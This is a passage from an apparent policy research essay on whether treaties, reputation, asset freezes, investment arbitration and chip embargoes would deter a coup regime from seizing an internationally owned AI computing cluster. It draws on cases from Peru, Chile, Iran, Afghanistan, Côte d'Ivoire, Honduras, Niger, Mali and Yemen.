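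The legal consequences came only in January 2018, when an Ivorian court sentenced Gbagbo, his last prime minister and two other ministers to 20 years each for robbing the bank's branch. Seven bailiffs who had drawn up official reports of the operation received three years each, according to Financial Afrik's *Former President Gbagbo and three of his former ministers sentenced* (2018). Gbagbo was then on trial in The Hague on other charges, and Ouattara pardoned him in 2022, so he never served the 20 years.

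The day after soldiers surrounded the bank, Gbagbo's government also seized the national electricity company and its distribution centre, citing national security. Unlike the bank, the company had no comparable treaty protecting its premises. If inviolability had made Gbagbo hesitate, one might have expected him to take the company first. The treaty did not visibly delay him, though the comparison is weak because he wanted the bank and the company for different purposes.

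### The cases compared

| Regime | What was inside | What the rulers wanted | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1949–54 | Opposition leader in the Colombian embassy | His arrest | Surrounded the embassy and litigated | He went into exile after five years |
| Chile, 1973–74 | Thousands of refugees in embassies | Arrest of some, acceptance abroad | Issued safe-conducts | Nearly all left the country |
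| Iran, 1979–81 | American diplomats and files | The shah's return and an advantage over moderates | Endorsed the students' seizure | Court ruled against Iran; captivity lasted 444 days |
| Afghanistan under the mujahideen, 1992–96 | Former president in a UN compound | Had reason to want revenge | Left him inside | He stayed four and a half years |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban, 1996 | The same man in the same compound | Revenge | Broke in and killed him | The Taliban kept Kabul until 2001 |
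| Honduras, 2009–10 | Deposed president in the Brazilian embassy | His arrest and silence | Blockaded the embassy and threatened entry | He left with a safe-conduct |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2011 | Regional central bank's cash and systems | Money for salaries | Seized the branches | Dakar cut the network; the regime fell in April |
| Niger, 2023–24 | French ambassador and embassy | French departure | Revoked his immunity and blockaded the embassy | France closed it |
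| Yemen under the Houthis, 2021–26 | UN staff and equipment | Control of suspected spies, and supplies | Raided offices and held staff | About 70 UN personnel still in detention |

The legal rule was broadly the same in all these cases, so it cannot by itself explain why some rulers entered protected premises and others did not. Kabul is the clearest example, because the compound was as inviolable on the night Najibullah died as it had been for the previous four and a half years. A regime's restraint does not prove that the law caused it, either. In Santiago, the junta respected the refugee houses almost as much as the embassies, although it could have changed the houses' status by decree.

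The law influenced how the more cautious regimes behaved. Peru and Honduras went to court, Chile issued passes and asked for extradition, and Niger revoked an ambassador's immunity. Each looked for a procedure that international law offered, or one like it, before it considered force. The regimes also treated the gate as a boundary. Chile's secret police murdered a UN employee after he had left the building, and Niger's police waited outside for an ambassador they had orders to expel. A treaty may therefore affect where a regime applies pressure more than whether it does. This helps people who can stay indoors, but it would help much less if the regime wanted the building itself.

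### Approval, value and reciprocity

A need for foreign approval explains several of the differences. Chile's junta wanted Italy to restore normal relations. Micheletti told The Washington Times that he wanted President Obama to send officials to see that Zelaya's removal had been constitutional. The United States had by then revoked his officials' visas and withheld millions of dollars in aid. He also needed other governments to accept the election due on 29 November. The Brookings commentary argued that he could preserve his remaining hope only by lifting the state of siege and leaving the embassy untouched. The Taliban fighters who broke into the compound in Kabul were not asking any foreign government for anything comparable that night.

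Côte d'Ivoire shows the limit of this explanation. Gbagbo badly wanted recognition, but most governments had already refused it by the time he seized the bank, and the bank had formally cut off his money a month earlier. The penalties that might have deterred the seizure were already in force, which left little marginal deterrence.

Some regimes gain support at home by defying foreigners. Iran's clerics did, and Mednick reported that Niger's junta used anti-French feeling to strengthen its position, with people chanting "Down with France" at rallies almost every day. Such support can partly offset the consequences of breaching inviolability, or even make a breach benefit the regime. But Niger suggests that approval isn't all that matters. The junta defied France and the threat of force from neighbouring states, and later nationalized a uranium mine run by a French company, but its police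 never stormed the embassy. The junta may have feared the reaction of the 1,500 French soldiers then in the country, or its blockade of the embassy may have been working well enough.

The value of the contents also helps to explain the pattern, if value is measured by how much entry would have added to the regime's power. Soldiers left Haya de la Torre and Zelaya alone, although both were their regimes' most prominent opponents, which would count against the explanation if value meant only the prominence of the person inside. Odría and Micheletti already controlled their countries, and a man confined to an embassy could not easily take that control away. An arrest would have brought satisfaction and perhaps some security, but also a serious quarrel. Gbagbo was running out of money to pay the soldiers who kept him in office. Taking the bank's premises probably improved his chances (p₁ − p₀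 in the earlier model) much more than entering the embassies would have improved Odría's or Micheletti's, and he acted three days after the region's leaders had reminded everyone that the bank was inviolable.

Disputes over refugees also have an easy solution that benefits both sides. A regime that lets an opponent fly to Mexico loses a prisoner but removes a political problem, which is why safe-conducts ended the standoffs in Lima and Tegucigalpa and emptied the embassies of Santiago. Gbagbo had no such solution, because he needed the bank's money and systems himself.

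Reciprocity suggests that embassies should fare better than international organizations, and the record loosely fits this. The regimes in Peru, Chile, Honduras and Niger largely kept their forces out of embassies, though Iran's rulers took over a working embassy and the Houthis seized a closed one. Rulers entered the premises of international organizations in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Yemen. In Chile, the UN economic commission's building and the refugee houses fared better than the people who worked or sheltered in them.

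However, that comparison is too crude to settle the matter. UN agencies often stay in wars that drive embassies out, as they did in Yemen, so their offices are exposed to the most dangerous hosts. Iran also had diplomats in Washington whom the United States could have arrested in return, and this did not protect the Americans in Tehran. Three of the four countries whose rulers left embassies alone are in Latin America, where diplomatic asylum is an old custom and politicians of every side have used it. A general there may respect an embassy because he might need asylum himself one day. This personal motive is hard to distinguish from reciprocity between states, and neither would protect a computing cluster unless its owners had something the host wanted to keep safe.

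### How far the sample can be trusted

These nine regimes are a small and non-random sample of the 472 successful coups in the Cline Center's count. They are well documented because something dramatic happened. After most coups, embassies carry on as before and journalists don't report it, so a fuller sample would probably show far more compliance. Much of that compliance would not show that inviolability restrained the new rulers, however, because they had no reason to want anything inside the premises.

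The timing is less reassuring, because several of the entries happened while power was still in dispute. The Taliban broke into the UN compound on the night they took Kabul, Gbagbo seized the bank while a rival president claimed his office, and the Houthis took the Mokha compound during an offensive. The students in Tehran acted while clerics and moderates were competing for control of the revolution. The regimes in Peru, Honduras and Niger, by contrast, had been in power for weeks or months when they decided against entry, and they could wait. Chile is a partial exception, because its junta respected most embassies from its first weeks, when it was still hunting its opponents. A faction that wanted an AI cluster in the middle of a coup would still be fighting for power, so its position would be closer to Gbagbo's than to Micheletti's in Honduras.

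Most of the cases also concern people inside embassies, whom a regime could wait out or send abroad. The Ivorian bank is the only case in which a ruler needed an asset on the premises to stay in power. One case cannot establish a rule, and Gbagbo had already lost most of the foreign support that a more cautious ruler would have tried to protect. But inviolability did not keep soldiers out of the bank, and the case is the closest precedent for a cluster that a faction believes it needs.

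## Recognition and reputation as restraints

Gbagbo had little international goodwill left to lose when his soldiers surrounded the central bank in Abidjan. Most new regimes still have some goodwill or hope to win it, and many scholars regard that hope as a main reason states comply with treaties that nobody can enforce.

### How lost trust is supposed to enforce a treaty

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman set out the theory at length in *How International Law Works* (2008). In Thompson's summary of the book, even a selfish state has reason to comply, because its partners may stop cooperating, others may punish it, or nobody may trust it with future agreements. Guzman emphasizes trust most. A state with credible promises negotiates better terms, and a breach makes its promises less credible. Withdrawing trust is also easier than punishing, because a sanction usually hurts the country that imposes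 it, whereas a government that declines to store its gold in an unreliable country protects its own interests.

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) gives a simple model of how a state loses trust. Other governments know roughly what the state would gain by breaking a treaty, and they expect a trustworthy state to resist a larger temptation than an untrustworthy one. They change their opinion only when the state's behavior surprises them. If the temptation is so large that any state would give in, a breach doesn't surprise them, and the state's reputation doesn't suffer.

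This weakens the protection that reputation gives the owners of a valuable cluster. In the earlier model, the faction gained 10 from seizing a slightly useful cluster and 60 from seizing a decisive one. Suppose foreign governments believe that a trustworthy regime would give up as much as 30 to keep its word, and an untrustworthy one only 5. A regime that seizes a cluster for a gain of 10 shows that it is untrustworthy. Either kind of regime would seize a cluster for a gain of 60, so doing so leaves its reputation unchanged. The earlier calculation held the breach cost at 30 throughout, which overstated it for a decisive cluster, where the part that comes from lost trust may disappear.

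The coup itself may also have already damaged the new rulers' reputation. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. If foreign governments concluded from the closing of parliament that the new rulers would break any promise for a gain above 5, seizing even a slightly useful cluster would not surprise them.

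*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that a violation can mark a state as a threat to others' security, which may be much worse than exclusion from future treaties. This cost could grow with the cluster's usefulness, since other governments would be alarmed if a regime seized a decisive cluster. But most of them would be alarmed even if no treaty protected the site, so only part of the cost would come from breaching inviolability.

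### How far the damage spreads

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that breaching one treaty does much harm to a state's other dealings. They argue that states have several reputations at once. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues when they wrote, but NATO officials had no reason to worry because they knew it had paid its bills to NATO. In their theory, a breach lowers trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

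If a host regime seized a protected cluster, the damage to its reputation would mainly affect agreements exposed to similar pressures. These are agreements that leave foreign property within a ruler's reach, such as those covering military bases, gold in vaults and foreign-owned factories. A fishing treaty would hardly be affected. Even factory owners might worry less if they thought that only a struggle for power could have prompted the seizure and that the struggle was over.

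Under the condition about value, the damage could spread much further. If an American regime seized a cluster that belonged partly to Britain and Japan, many less favoured countries would have to assume that their own agreements were no safer. The great powers would learn little about how a host would treat them if it seized a site from small and distant partners. Downs and Jones call it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to powerful states, which need it least. A cluster's smaller owners would benefit from a partner that the host could not alarm without serious harm to itself.

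Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen a treaty as well as weaken it. If only a state's conduct in trade affects its reputation as a trading partner, each trade dispute matters more to that reputation. By the same reasoning, a country that hoped to build its economy on hosting foreign computers would be reluctant to raid one of them. A country with a single cluster and no plans for another would have less reason to protect its reputation as a host.

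Downs and Jones also distinguish lost trust from coercion. Governments that impose trade sanctions over broken arms agreements are usually trying to make the offender back down, and they would do so even if they still expected it to honour its trade treaties. Much of what people call reputational damage is pressure of this kind, which depends on someone being willing to apply it.

### Leaders with short horizons

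Brewster's main objection to Guzman's book, in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), is that states last for centuries but the leaders who decide whether to break a treaty may be gone in a year. Much of the damage to the state's reputation therefore falls on their successors. A dictator with firm support may expect to rule indefinitely and so care about that damage, while one who faces serious opposition at home may expect to lose power soon and care very little.

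A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that lost trust costs a regime 3 in every year that it remains in power, starting next year, and that its chance of surviving each year is s. Its expected loss is

3(s + s² + s³ + …) = 3s/(1 − s).

With a 90% chance of surviving each year, the regime expects to lose 27, nearly the full breach cost of 30 in the earlier examples. With a 50% chance, it expects to lose only 3.

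Zhu Qi's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses a dataset of self-coups from 1945 to 2024 and finds that leaders installed by coups have significantly shorter tenures than leaders who extend their own rule through self-coups. Reputation should therefore matter more to leaders who carry out self-coups than to those newly installed by coups.

Brewster adds that foreign governments can see when a country changes its rulers. If they blame a breach on the people who committed it, the next government can easily repair the damage to the country's reputation. That helps the country, but it also gives officials who care about its long-term standing less reason to resist the breach.

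Brewster's longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), objects to the way scholars use the idea of reputation. Nobody has a good measure of how much a violation would harm a state's reputation, so a theorist can say that the expected harm was large whenever a state complied and small whenever it did not. The figures above have the same weakness because the 3 a year is an assumption.

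### A new regime's need for acceptance

New regimes are an exception in Downs and Jones's theory. They have not yet had time to earn separate reputations, so an early breach affects everything else they hope to negotiate. Partners are also likely to test them with minor agreements before trusting them with important ones. A regime that wants the important ones therefore has reason to behave well at first, though Downs and Jones expect this incentive to fade fairly quickly.

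Recognition makes the incentive stronger. A recognized government can usually draw on the state's money abroad, occupy its seat at the United Nations and sign agreements in its name. But this protects a cluster only if foreign governments make recognition depend on how the regime treats the cluster, and they may have little opportunity to do so. The leader of a self-coup already holds the UN seat and the state's bank accounts abroad. Britain stopped formally recognizing governments in 1980 and now decides only what dealings to have with whoever is in charge.

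Other governments may also withhold recognition for reasons that have nothing to do with treaties. The Taliban badly wanted recognition after they retook Kabul in August 2021, but no state formally granted it until Russia did almost four years later. In April 2023 they nevertheless banned Afghan women from working for the United Nations, which called the ban unlawful under its Charter. Western governments had many other objections to Taliban rule, above all the closing of secondary schools to girls, so the Taliban could reasonably expect that giving way on UN staff alone would not win their recognition.

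Some evidence suggests that outside approval can change what coup leaders do. In their 2008 draft *Electoral Reversals*, Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov found that most successful coup leaders kept power for themselves before the end of the Cold War, while 74% of successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections. Sharan Grewal and Yasser Kureshi, who studied military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 in *How to sell a coup*, argue that officers who overthrow an elected leader are less likely to hold elections afterwards, except when they are tied to American military aid. Foreign approval seems to matter most when a regime depends on a particular donor. An election is also a fairly safe concession, since the regime can organize the vote and win it, whereas leaving a useful cluster alone could mean giving up much more.

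### What coup leaders promise

Coup leaders evidently adjust their public statements to foreign audiences. In *Coups and framing*, Yukawa, Hidaka and Kushima (2020) compiled the statements that followed every successful coup between 1975 and 2014. They found that since the Cold War, militaries have tended to deny that their action was a coup and to present it as democratic. Their earlier paper, *Coups, Justification, and Democracy* (2019), attributes the decline of this appeal to democracy in the later 2000s to the rise and fall of anti-coup sentiment abroad.

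In *Our rule is only temporary*, Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023) found statistical evidence that coup leaders' promises of temporary rule reduce both protests at home and hostile reactions abroad, but only after the Cold War. However, a promise to hand over power differs from a promise to keep treaties, and three recent juntas made both.

Gabonese officers announced their coup on 30 August 2023. In the statement printed in SaharaReporters' *Our General Elections, Truncated Results Are Cancelled* (2023), they annulled an election, closed the borders and dissolved the government, both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Court. They also reaffirmed "our commitment to respecting Gabon's commitments to the national and international community". On 31 August their spokesman gave the same assurance about Gabon's obligations to its lenders, according to the Gabonese daily L'Union (2023).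 He also announced that the Constitutional Court would temporarily return and that the junta's leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, would be sworn in on 4 September. On 1 September, L'Union reported, Oligui Nguema repeated the pledge in person to foreign diplomats in the capital.

The junta in Niger promised on 26 July 2023 to respect all the country's commitments. Eight days later it denounced its military agreements with France, and within about a month it was blockading the French embassy. Mali's colonels promised on 19 August 2020 to respect all past agreements, and named the UN peacekeeping mission and the French forces in the country as their partners. But they ended Mali's defence agreements with France in May 2022 and told the peacekeepers to leave in June 2023.

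Some of these decisions were lawful or arguably so, because a government can end many agreements by giving notice and peacekeepers generally need the host's consent. A clearer breach came in January 2024, when Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso declared that they were leaving the West African bloc ECOWAS at once, although its treaty requires a year's notice.

Gabon's rulers kept their word better, but they had less reason to break it. Oligui Nguema stayed on good terms with France, won a presidential election in April 2025 and had no foreign dispute that a breach would have helped him win. Guzman illustrates the general point with an imaginary treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Neither country would earn any trust by keeping the promise, because neither would be tempted to break it.

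Any regime can easily promise to honour treaties, so foreign governments cannot tell from the promise alone which regimes mean it. A junta could make this promise while its soldiers were copying a cluster's model weights. To convince the cluster's owners, it would have to do something that a dishonest regime would avoid, such as withdrawing its troops from the site and letting foreign engineers come and go.

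### What the statistical studies can tell

No statistical study has measured how inviolability affects regimes born of coups. The closest work, *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) by the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, examines when states violated their alliances between 1919 and 1989. It found that non-democracies were more likely to violate an alliance when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, while in democracies such a change made little difference.

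Many coups bring this kind of change, so the finding should worry a cluster's owners. A self-coup is harder to classify, because the leader keeps the same supporters but dismantles the institutions that may make democracies reliable. The comparison with alliances is also limited because inviolability requires less of a state, which only has to stay out of a building, whereas an alliance can oblige it to fight a war. But a government can gain a valuable machine by violating inviolability, which it usually can't do by abandoning an ally.

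Studies of compliance face a more basic difficulty, because states may join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that members of the International Monetary Fund who accepted Article VIII of its charter, and so promised not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports, usually kept the promise. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein asked whether the promise had changed their behaviour or they had been willing all along. When she estimated the decision to accept the article and the later behaviour together, to allow for unobserved traits that might affect both, the promise appeared to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year that it still had an effect when they matched states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not.

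The same doubt applies to a host that has respected a cluster for twenty years. Its governments may have signed the treaty because they never wanted to raid the cluster. If so, their record is weak evidence of how a usurper who inherits the treaty would behave. His compliance would be more informative, because he did not choose to sign, but it would still not prove that the treaty restrained him.

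The widest survey, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other fields, including security and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results.

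These are averages over whole fields of policy, and most of the governments studied were not fighting for survival. The comparison does not cover rules on protected premises, so a poor average for security treaties does not show that such rules fail. But the finding on enforcement suggests that a cluster's owners should not rely on the host's concern for its reputation. They might do better with a treaty that worked more like a trade agreement, under which a host that seized the site on its territory would lose access to models and chips elsewhere.

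### When reputation restrains a regime, and when it does not

Reputation is most likely to protect a cluster when the regime expects to last and needs things that foreigners can withhold. Micheletti's government in Honduras partly fitted that description in 2009, since it needed other countries to accept the coming election. A regime in its third year that is negotiating foreign loans would fit it better. A faction on the first night of a coup may want recognition just as much, but it can benefit from it only if it survives the night.

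The regime must also lack a good excuse. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how accused governments first deny responsibility or call the violation an accident, then play down its seriousness or commit themselves to the rules again. A faction could do most of this in one broadcast announcing that its troops had entered the cluster to prevent sabotage and would leave when order returned. A legal plea of necessity would probably fail, because the 2001 articles on state responsibility deny it to a state that helped to cause the emergency. Foreign governments that wanted to keep trading might accept the story anyway, though this would be harder if the owners could publish camera footage and a record showing that nobody had asked for their consent.

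A faction that expects the cluster to make it dominant has little reason to care what others think of its promises. Trust helps a government persuade other countries to lend, sell and cooperate. Leaders who believed that AI would soon give them better weapons, replace their foreign engineers and let them dictate terms to their neighbours would expect to do much less persuading. They would also expect to rule for a long time, which normally makes reputation more valuable. Raising the chance of surviving each year from 90% to 99% raises the multiplier s/(1 − s) from 9 to 99. But if the yearly loss from being distrusted falls from 3 to 0.05, the total loss is still only about 5, compared with 27 for the ordinary regime.

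Such leaders might well be mistaken. Even a very capable AI system needs replacement chips, and for some years the regime would probably have to buy them, or the machines that make them, from the countries it had just robbed. That dependence would restrain the leaders only if they considered it before sending in troops.

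## Economic loss as a restraint

The threat of an economic penalty, such as an end to chip sales, protects a cluster only if the regime would avoid the penalty by leaving the cluster alone. A country often loses aid, loans and trade after a coup regardless of how its new rulers treat foreign premises, so these losses give the rulers no reason to stay out of those premises.

### Losses the coup has already caused

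Niger's junta had little left to lose economically when it blockaded the French embassy, because the region had already imposed nearly all the economic penalties it could. On 30 July 2023, four days after the coup, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Niger, halted financial transactions and froze the state's money at the regional central bank. Nigeria, which supplied most of Niger's electricity, cut off the supply. The blockade began about a month after the ECOWAS sanctions.

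Sanctions already in force can still protect a site if governments offer to lift them in return for good behaviour. ECOWAS instead asked for the release of President Bazoum and a return to constitutional rule. It lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024 without obtaining either.

Outsiders can threaten to withdraw more from a president who has carried out a self-coup than from a junta already under embargo. American law bars most aid to a government after a coup in which the armed forces play a decisive part, but a president who closes the legislature with the help of police and loyal judges may keep the aid. Trade and investment may also continue while foreign governments wait to see what happens. Such a president would risk losing the aid, trade and investment by seizing a cluster.

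### The freeze of Iranian assets

On 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter froze all Iranian government property under American control, about $12 billion in deposits, gold and securities. The United States had left Iran's deposits alone for the nine months between the revolution and the seizure. Carter acted that morning because Iran had announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks, but Iran would hardly have made that announcement without the quarrel over the embassy. The freeze therefore counts as a cost of breaching the embassy's inviolability.

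Iran held the hostages for another 14 months after the United States froze its assets. During that time the shah died and Iraq invaded Iran, and by the time Iran settled, Ronald Reagan was about to take office. Nobody can say how much the freeze contributed to the settlement.

Under the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, which Algeria mediated, the United States agreed to move $7.955 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The money arrived the next day and Iran released the hostages. Of this, $3.667 billion repaid Iran's bank loans, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank claims, and about $2.87 billion went to Iran. Another $1 billion later went into an account to pay American companies that won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to refill that account whenever it fell below $500 million.

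Iran at first received about a quarter of the $12 billion in frozen assets as cash, but much of the rest went to pay Iran's own debts. The penalty was therefore much smaller than $12 billion, and consisted mainly of 14 months without the money and a weaker position in negotiations with creditors.

Governments can trade an asset freeze for concessions because they can lift it, and Iran could return the hostages in exchange. A regime that had copied a cluster's model weights could return the building and keep the copies, so a similar bargain would give the owners back their hardware but not their control of the models.

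A freeze also works only on a host that keeps money abroad. The United States, the main host under MacAskill's plan, holds most of its gold at home and borrows in its own currency. Foreign governments would have to target the overseas property of an American faction's members and backers. Even a very large freeze can fail against a determined government. Western states froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia kept fighting.

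### Niger and the Somaïr uranium mine

Mines are a commercial parallel to a cluster because they are expensive, immobile and often foreign-owned. Their owners can usually take the host to arbitration, but no treaty makes the premises inviolable. Mines therefore show how a coup regime treats a valuable foreign site when its owner has little legal protection beyond a claim for money.

Orano, the French state's nuclear fuel company, owned 63.4% of Somaïr, which ran a uranium mine at Arlit in northern Niger. A Nigerien state company owned the rest. After the 2023 coup the junta kept the border with Benin closed, so Orano could no longer ship uranium through the port of Cotonou. In late 2024 Orano decided to pause production, according to *À qui profitera l'uranium du Niger ?* (2026), an article by the French campaign group Survie. The coup had therefore stopped the mine's earnings before the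 junta took it over.

Orano lost operational control in December 2024 and turned to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose tribunals hear foreign investors' claims against states. ICSID registered two claims on 5 March 2025, according to the case list in italaw's *Sibidi Emmanuel Darankoum*. The pending claims did not stop the junta from detaining Orano's representative, Ibrahim Courmo, in May or nationalizing Somaïr on 19 June. Orano received no compensation for the nationalization, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2025*.

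On 23 September 2025 a tribunal ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the withheld uranium and asked it to release Courmo, according to Orano's announcement, *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger*. Two months later Orano condemned a shipment that had left the mine in breach of the order. Within days state television announced that Niger would put the uranium on the international market, as World Nuclear News' *Niger reveals plans to sell Somaïr uranium* reported. In May 2026 the government cancelled the 1968 concession at Arlit, and in August it awarded Orano's former permit to a new state company, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026).

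The order had more effect on buyers. Orano had threatened legal action, including criminal complaints, against third parties who took the uranium. Hessoun (2026), in *Uranium du Niger*, reported at the end of May that Niger had exported no uranium since the nationalization. More than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, were stuck in the country. The mining minister, Colonel Ousmane Abarchi, complained of "quasi-harassment" through the courts and acknowledged that the litigation was blocking sales. Exports were also difficult because landlocked Niger had fallen out with Benin and Togo and lost reliable access to their ports.

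The junta made one small concession in February 2026, when its leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, offered to return about 95 tonnes as Orano's share, roughly a twentieth of the stranded stock. No agreement had followed by the end of May. In August, according to *Uranium du Niger* (Noude, 2026), a Romanian company was interested in a third of the uranium held at Niamey airport. On 2 October, *Uranium* (Amoussou, 2026) reported that Niger was offering nearly 1,000 tonnes for sale and talking to the Russians. Abarchi insisted that his country could sell to whomever it wanted. A French lawsuit would pose less risk to a Russian state company than to most buyers.

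Niger did settle with another foreign investor. In 2024 it withdrew the Canadian company GoviEx's rights to the undeveloped Madaouela deposit, where GoviEx had invested about $160 million. GoviEx filed an ICSID claim that December, and both sides suspended the case a month later to negotiate. Under a convention signed in September 2026, GoviEx's successor owns 60% of the new operating company, Niger owns 40%, and the successor will drop the arbitration, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project* (2026). The claim may have helped the investor recover part of its loss, but Niger also had a reason to settle because it needed someone to build the mine.

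### Mali and Barrick's gold

Mali's military government won better terms from a richer site. The Canadian company Barrick owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex and Mali 20%. From 2023 the government demanded higher taxes and a larger state share under a new mining code, and Barrick resisted these demands. Mali imprisoned four of the company's local executives for a year and issued an arrest warrant for its chief executive, according to MiningMX's *Barrick executive visits Mali in sign of improved relations* (2026). The mines stopped work in January 2025, and in June a court-appointed administrator took control of them.

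Barrick had also gone to ICSID, which on 31 October 2025 refused to speed up the case, according to a timeline by Crest Africa. The two sides settled within four weeks. Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali* reports that Barrick agreed to pay about $430 million and withdraw its claims in return for its position in Mali. Mining Technology, citing two people who spoke to Reuters, adds that Mali extended the mine permit by ten years and that Barrick accepted the new code.

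Barrick therefore paid the state that had jailed its staff, and it also dropped its claims in order to recover the mines. The claims may have reduced the payment, but they did not keep the administrator out. By late 2026 relations were friendly. On 25 November the head of Barrick's international business met Mali's prime minister and reaffirmed that the company would follow the code.

The dispute was expensive for Mali too. Barrick's complex produced 723,000 ounces of gold in 2024 but only about 190,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Ecofin Agency's *Barrick's Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026). The government accepted months of lost output from the country's largest gold producer to get better terms. Investors were not permanently deterred either. Barrick and GoviEx's successor both came back, as they had already invested money that they could recover only by returning.

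In both countries, legal claims affected the price of a settlement or the sale of the product far more than the decision to take the site. A cluster's owners would have even less leverage of this kind. Niger needs buyers for its uranium, and Orano could threaten them with legal action, but a regime that seized a cluster could use the computing power without selling anything.

### What investment treaties offer the owners of data centres

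Private owners of a seized data centre might have a claim like those against Niger and Mali. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel advertises its services in this field, cites a count of at least 2,608 international investment agreements in force. Most bilateral investment treaties forbid expropriation without prompt, adequate and effective compensation. They also typically require fair treatment and "full protection and security", and let investors move their funds out of the country. The usual remedy is money, and Quinn Emanuel warns that a claim cannot replace political-risk protection in investors' contracts.

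Tribunals have little experience with technology. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) found relatively few claims by technology companies, and mixed results in those that had ended. Tribunals often ask whether an investment involved a contribution, some risk and a certain duration, and a data centre may well pass that test. Whether data can count as a protected investment is unresolved. The owners of model weights could argue that the weights are intellectual property, but a tribunal would have to value something nobody normally sells.

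A multinational cluster would face two more obstacles. ICSID hears claims by nationals of one member state against another member state, so an international organization that owned the chips could not bring one. A company usually needs a treaty between its own country and the host to bring a claim. Of the eight partners that MacAskill suggests for the United States, only South Korea has a treaty in force that lets its investors take new disputes with the United States to arbitration. The cluster's owners would have to write an arbitration clause into the headquarters agreement.

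If the owners won, courts in every ICSID member state would have to enforce the award as if it were a local judgment. But the ICSID Convention leaves state immunity intact, so the owners could not seize embassies, warships or most central-bank reserves.

Delay weakens the threat of an award, as it weakens the threat of lost reputation, if the rulers may soon fall. Suppose that a penalty of 30 hurts the rulers only if they are still in power when it comes due:

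| When the penalty comes due | Expected cost with a 50% chance of surviving each year | Expected cost with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 days, like the Iranian freeze | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| After one year | 15 | 27 |
| After four years, a common length for an arbitration | 1.9 | 19.7 |

The chips would also be old by the time a tribunal made an award. Large technology companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, releases a new generation roughly every year. On a five-year schedule, a chip keeps only a fifth of its book value after four years. A tribunal could value the chips at the date of the seizure and add interest, so the owners' claim need not lose value as the chips age. But the regime would have used the chips when they were most useful, and could then return them when they were almost worthless.

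### Chips, parts and software

Chips age quickly, so a regime that wanted to stay near the frontier would soon need new ones, which gives suppliers more leverage than the courts. Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. The fast memory beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies lead the market for several chipmaking chemicals.

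If a small country hosted the cluster, the United States could stop most replacements on its own by refusing export licences. If the United States were the host, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Taiwan would decide whether to stop them. An American regime could take over TSMC's factories in Arizona, but those also need ASML's spare parts and imported chemicals. Taiwan might not dare to refuse deliveries, because it relies on American arms.

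A cut-off would act more slowly than a remote shut-off. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year, but in practice technicians can restart or repair many of them. Withholding software would also take time to hurt the regime, because installed drivers would keep working, though the regime would have to fix bugs and security holes without the manufacturer's help.

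The regime would fall behind its rivals long before its machines broke down. Suppose it starts with as much computing power as they have, loses 9% of it each year and can buy no more, while they double theirs annually. It would have 46% of their computing power after one year and 9% after three. This would worry a leader who planned to govern with AI for a decade, but it would do little to stop a faction that needed the cluster for two weeks to win a struggle for power.

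Suppliers would also have to reserve the embargo for a breach of inviolability, which means they would have to keep delivering even after an American president closed Congress. The treaty could provide that deliveries end automatically if troops enter the premises without consent, whatever each government decides about the coup. Such a clause needs a clear trigger, and a breach of inviolability would be one.

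### Whether advanced AI would make sanctions harmless

A regime that held the world's most capable AI might not fear these losses. Its models could replace foreign engineers, find substitutes for banned imports, and help smugglers hide their shipments. Other countries might also decide against sanctions if their hospitals and companies ran on the regime's models, because cutting ties would hurt them at once. In the earlier model, both q and C would fall just as the cluster became more useful to the faction. The regime might also need only months to gain a decisive military lead, while sanctions usually take years to do serious damage.

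Much of this argument depends on the regime having better AI than anyone else. The other founders in MacAskill's plan have half of the computing power. If they could still run the same models after the seizure, their companies could use them without the regime's permission, and their governments would have equally good AI to help enforce an embargo. The argument is much stronger if one country hosts nearly all the computing power, or if the faction can disable the other sites.

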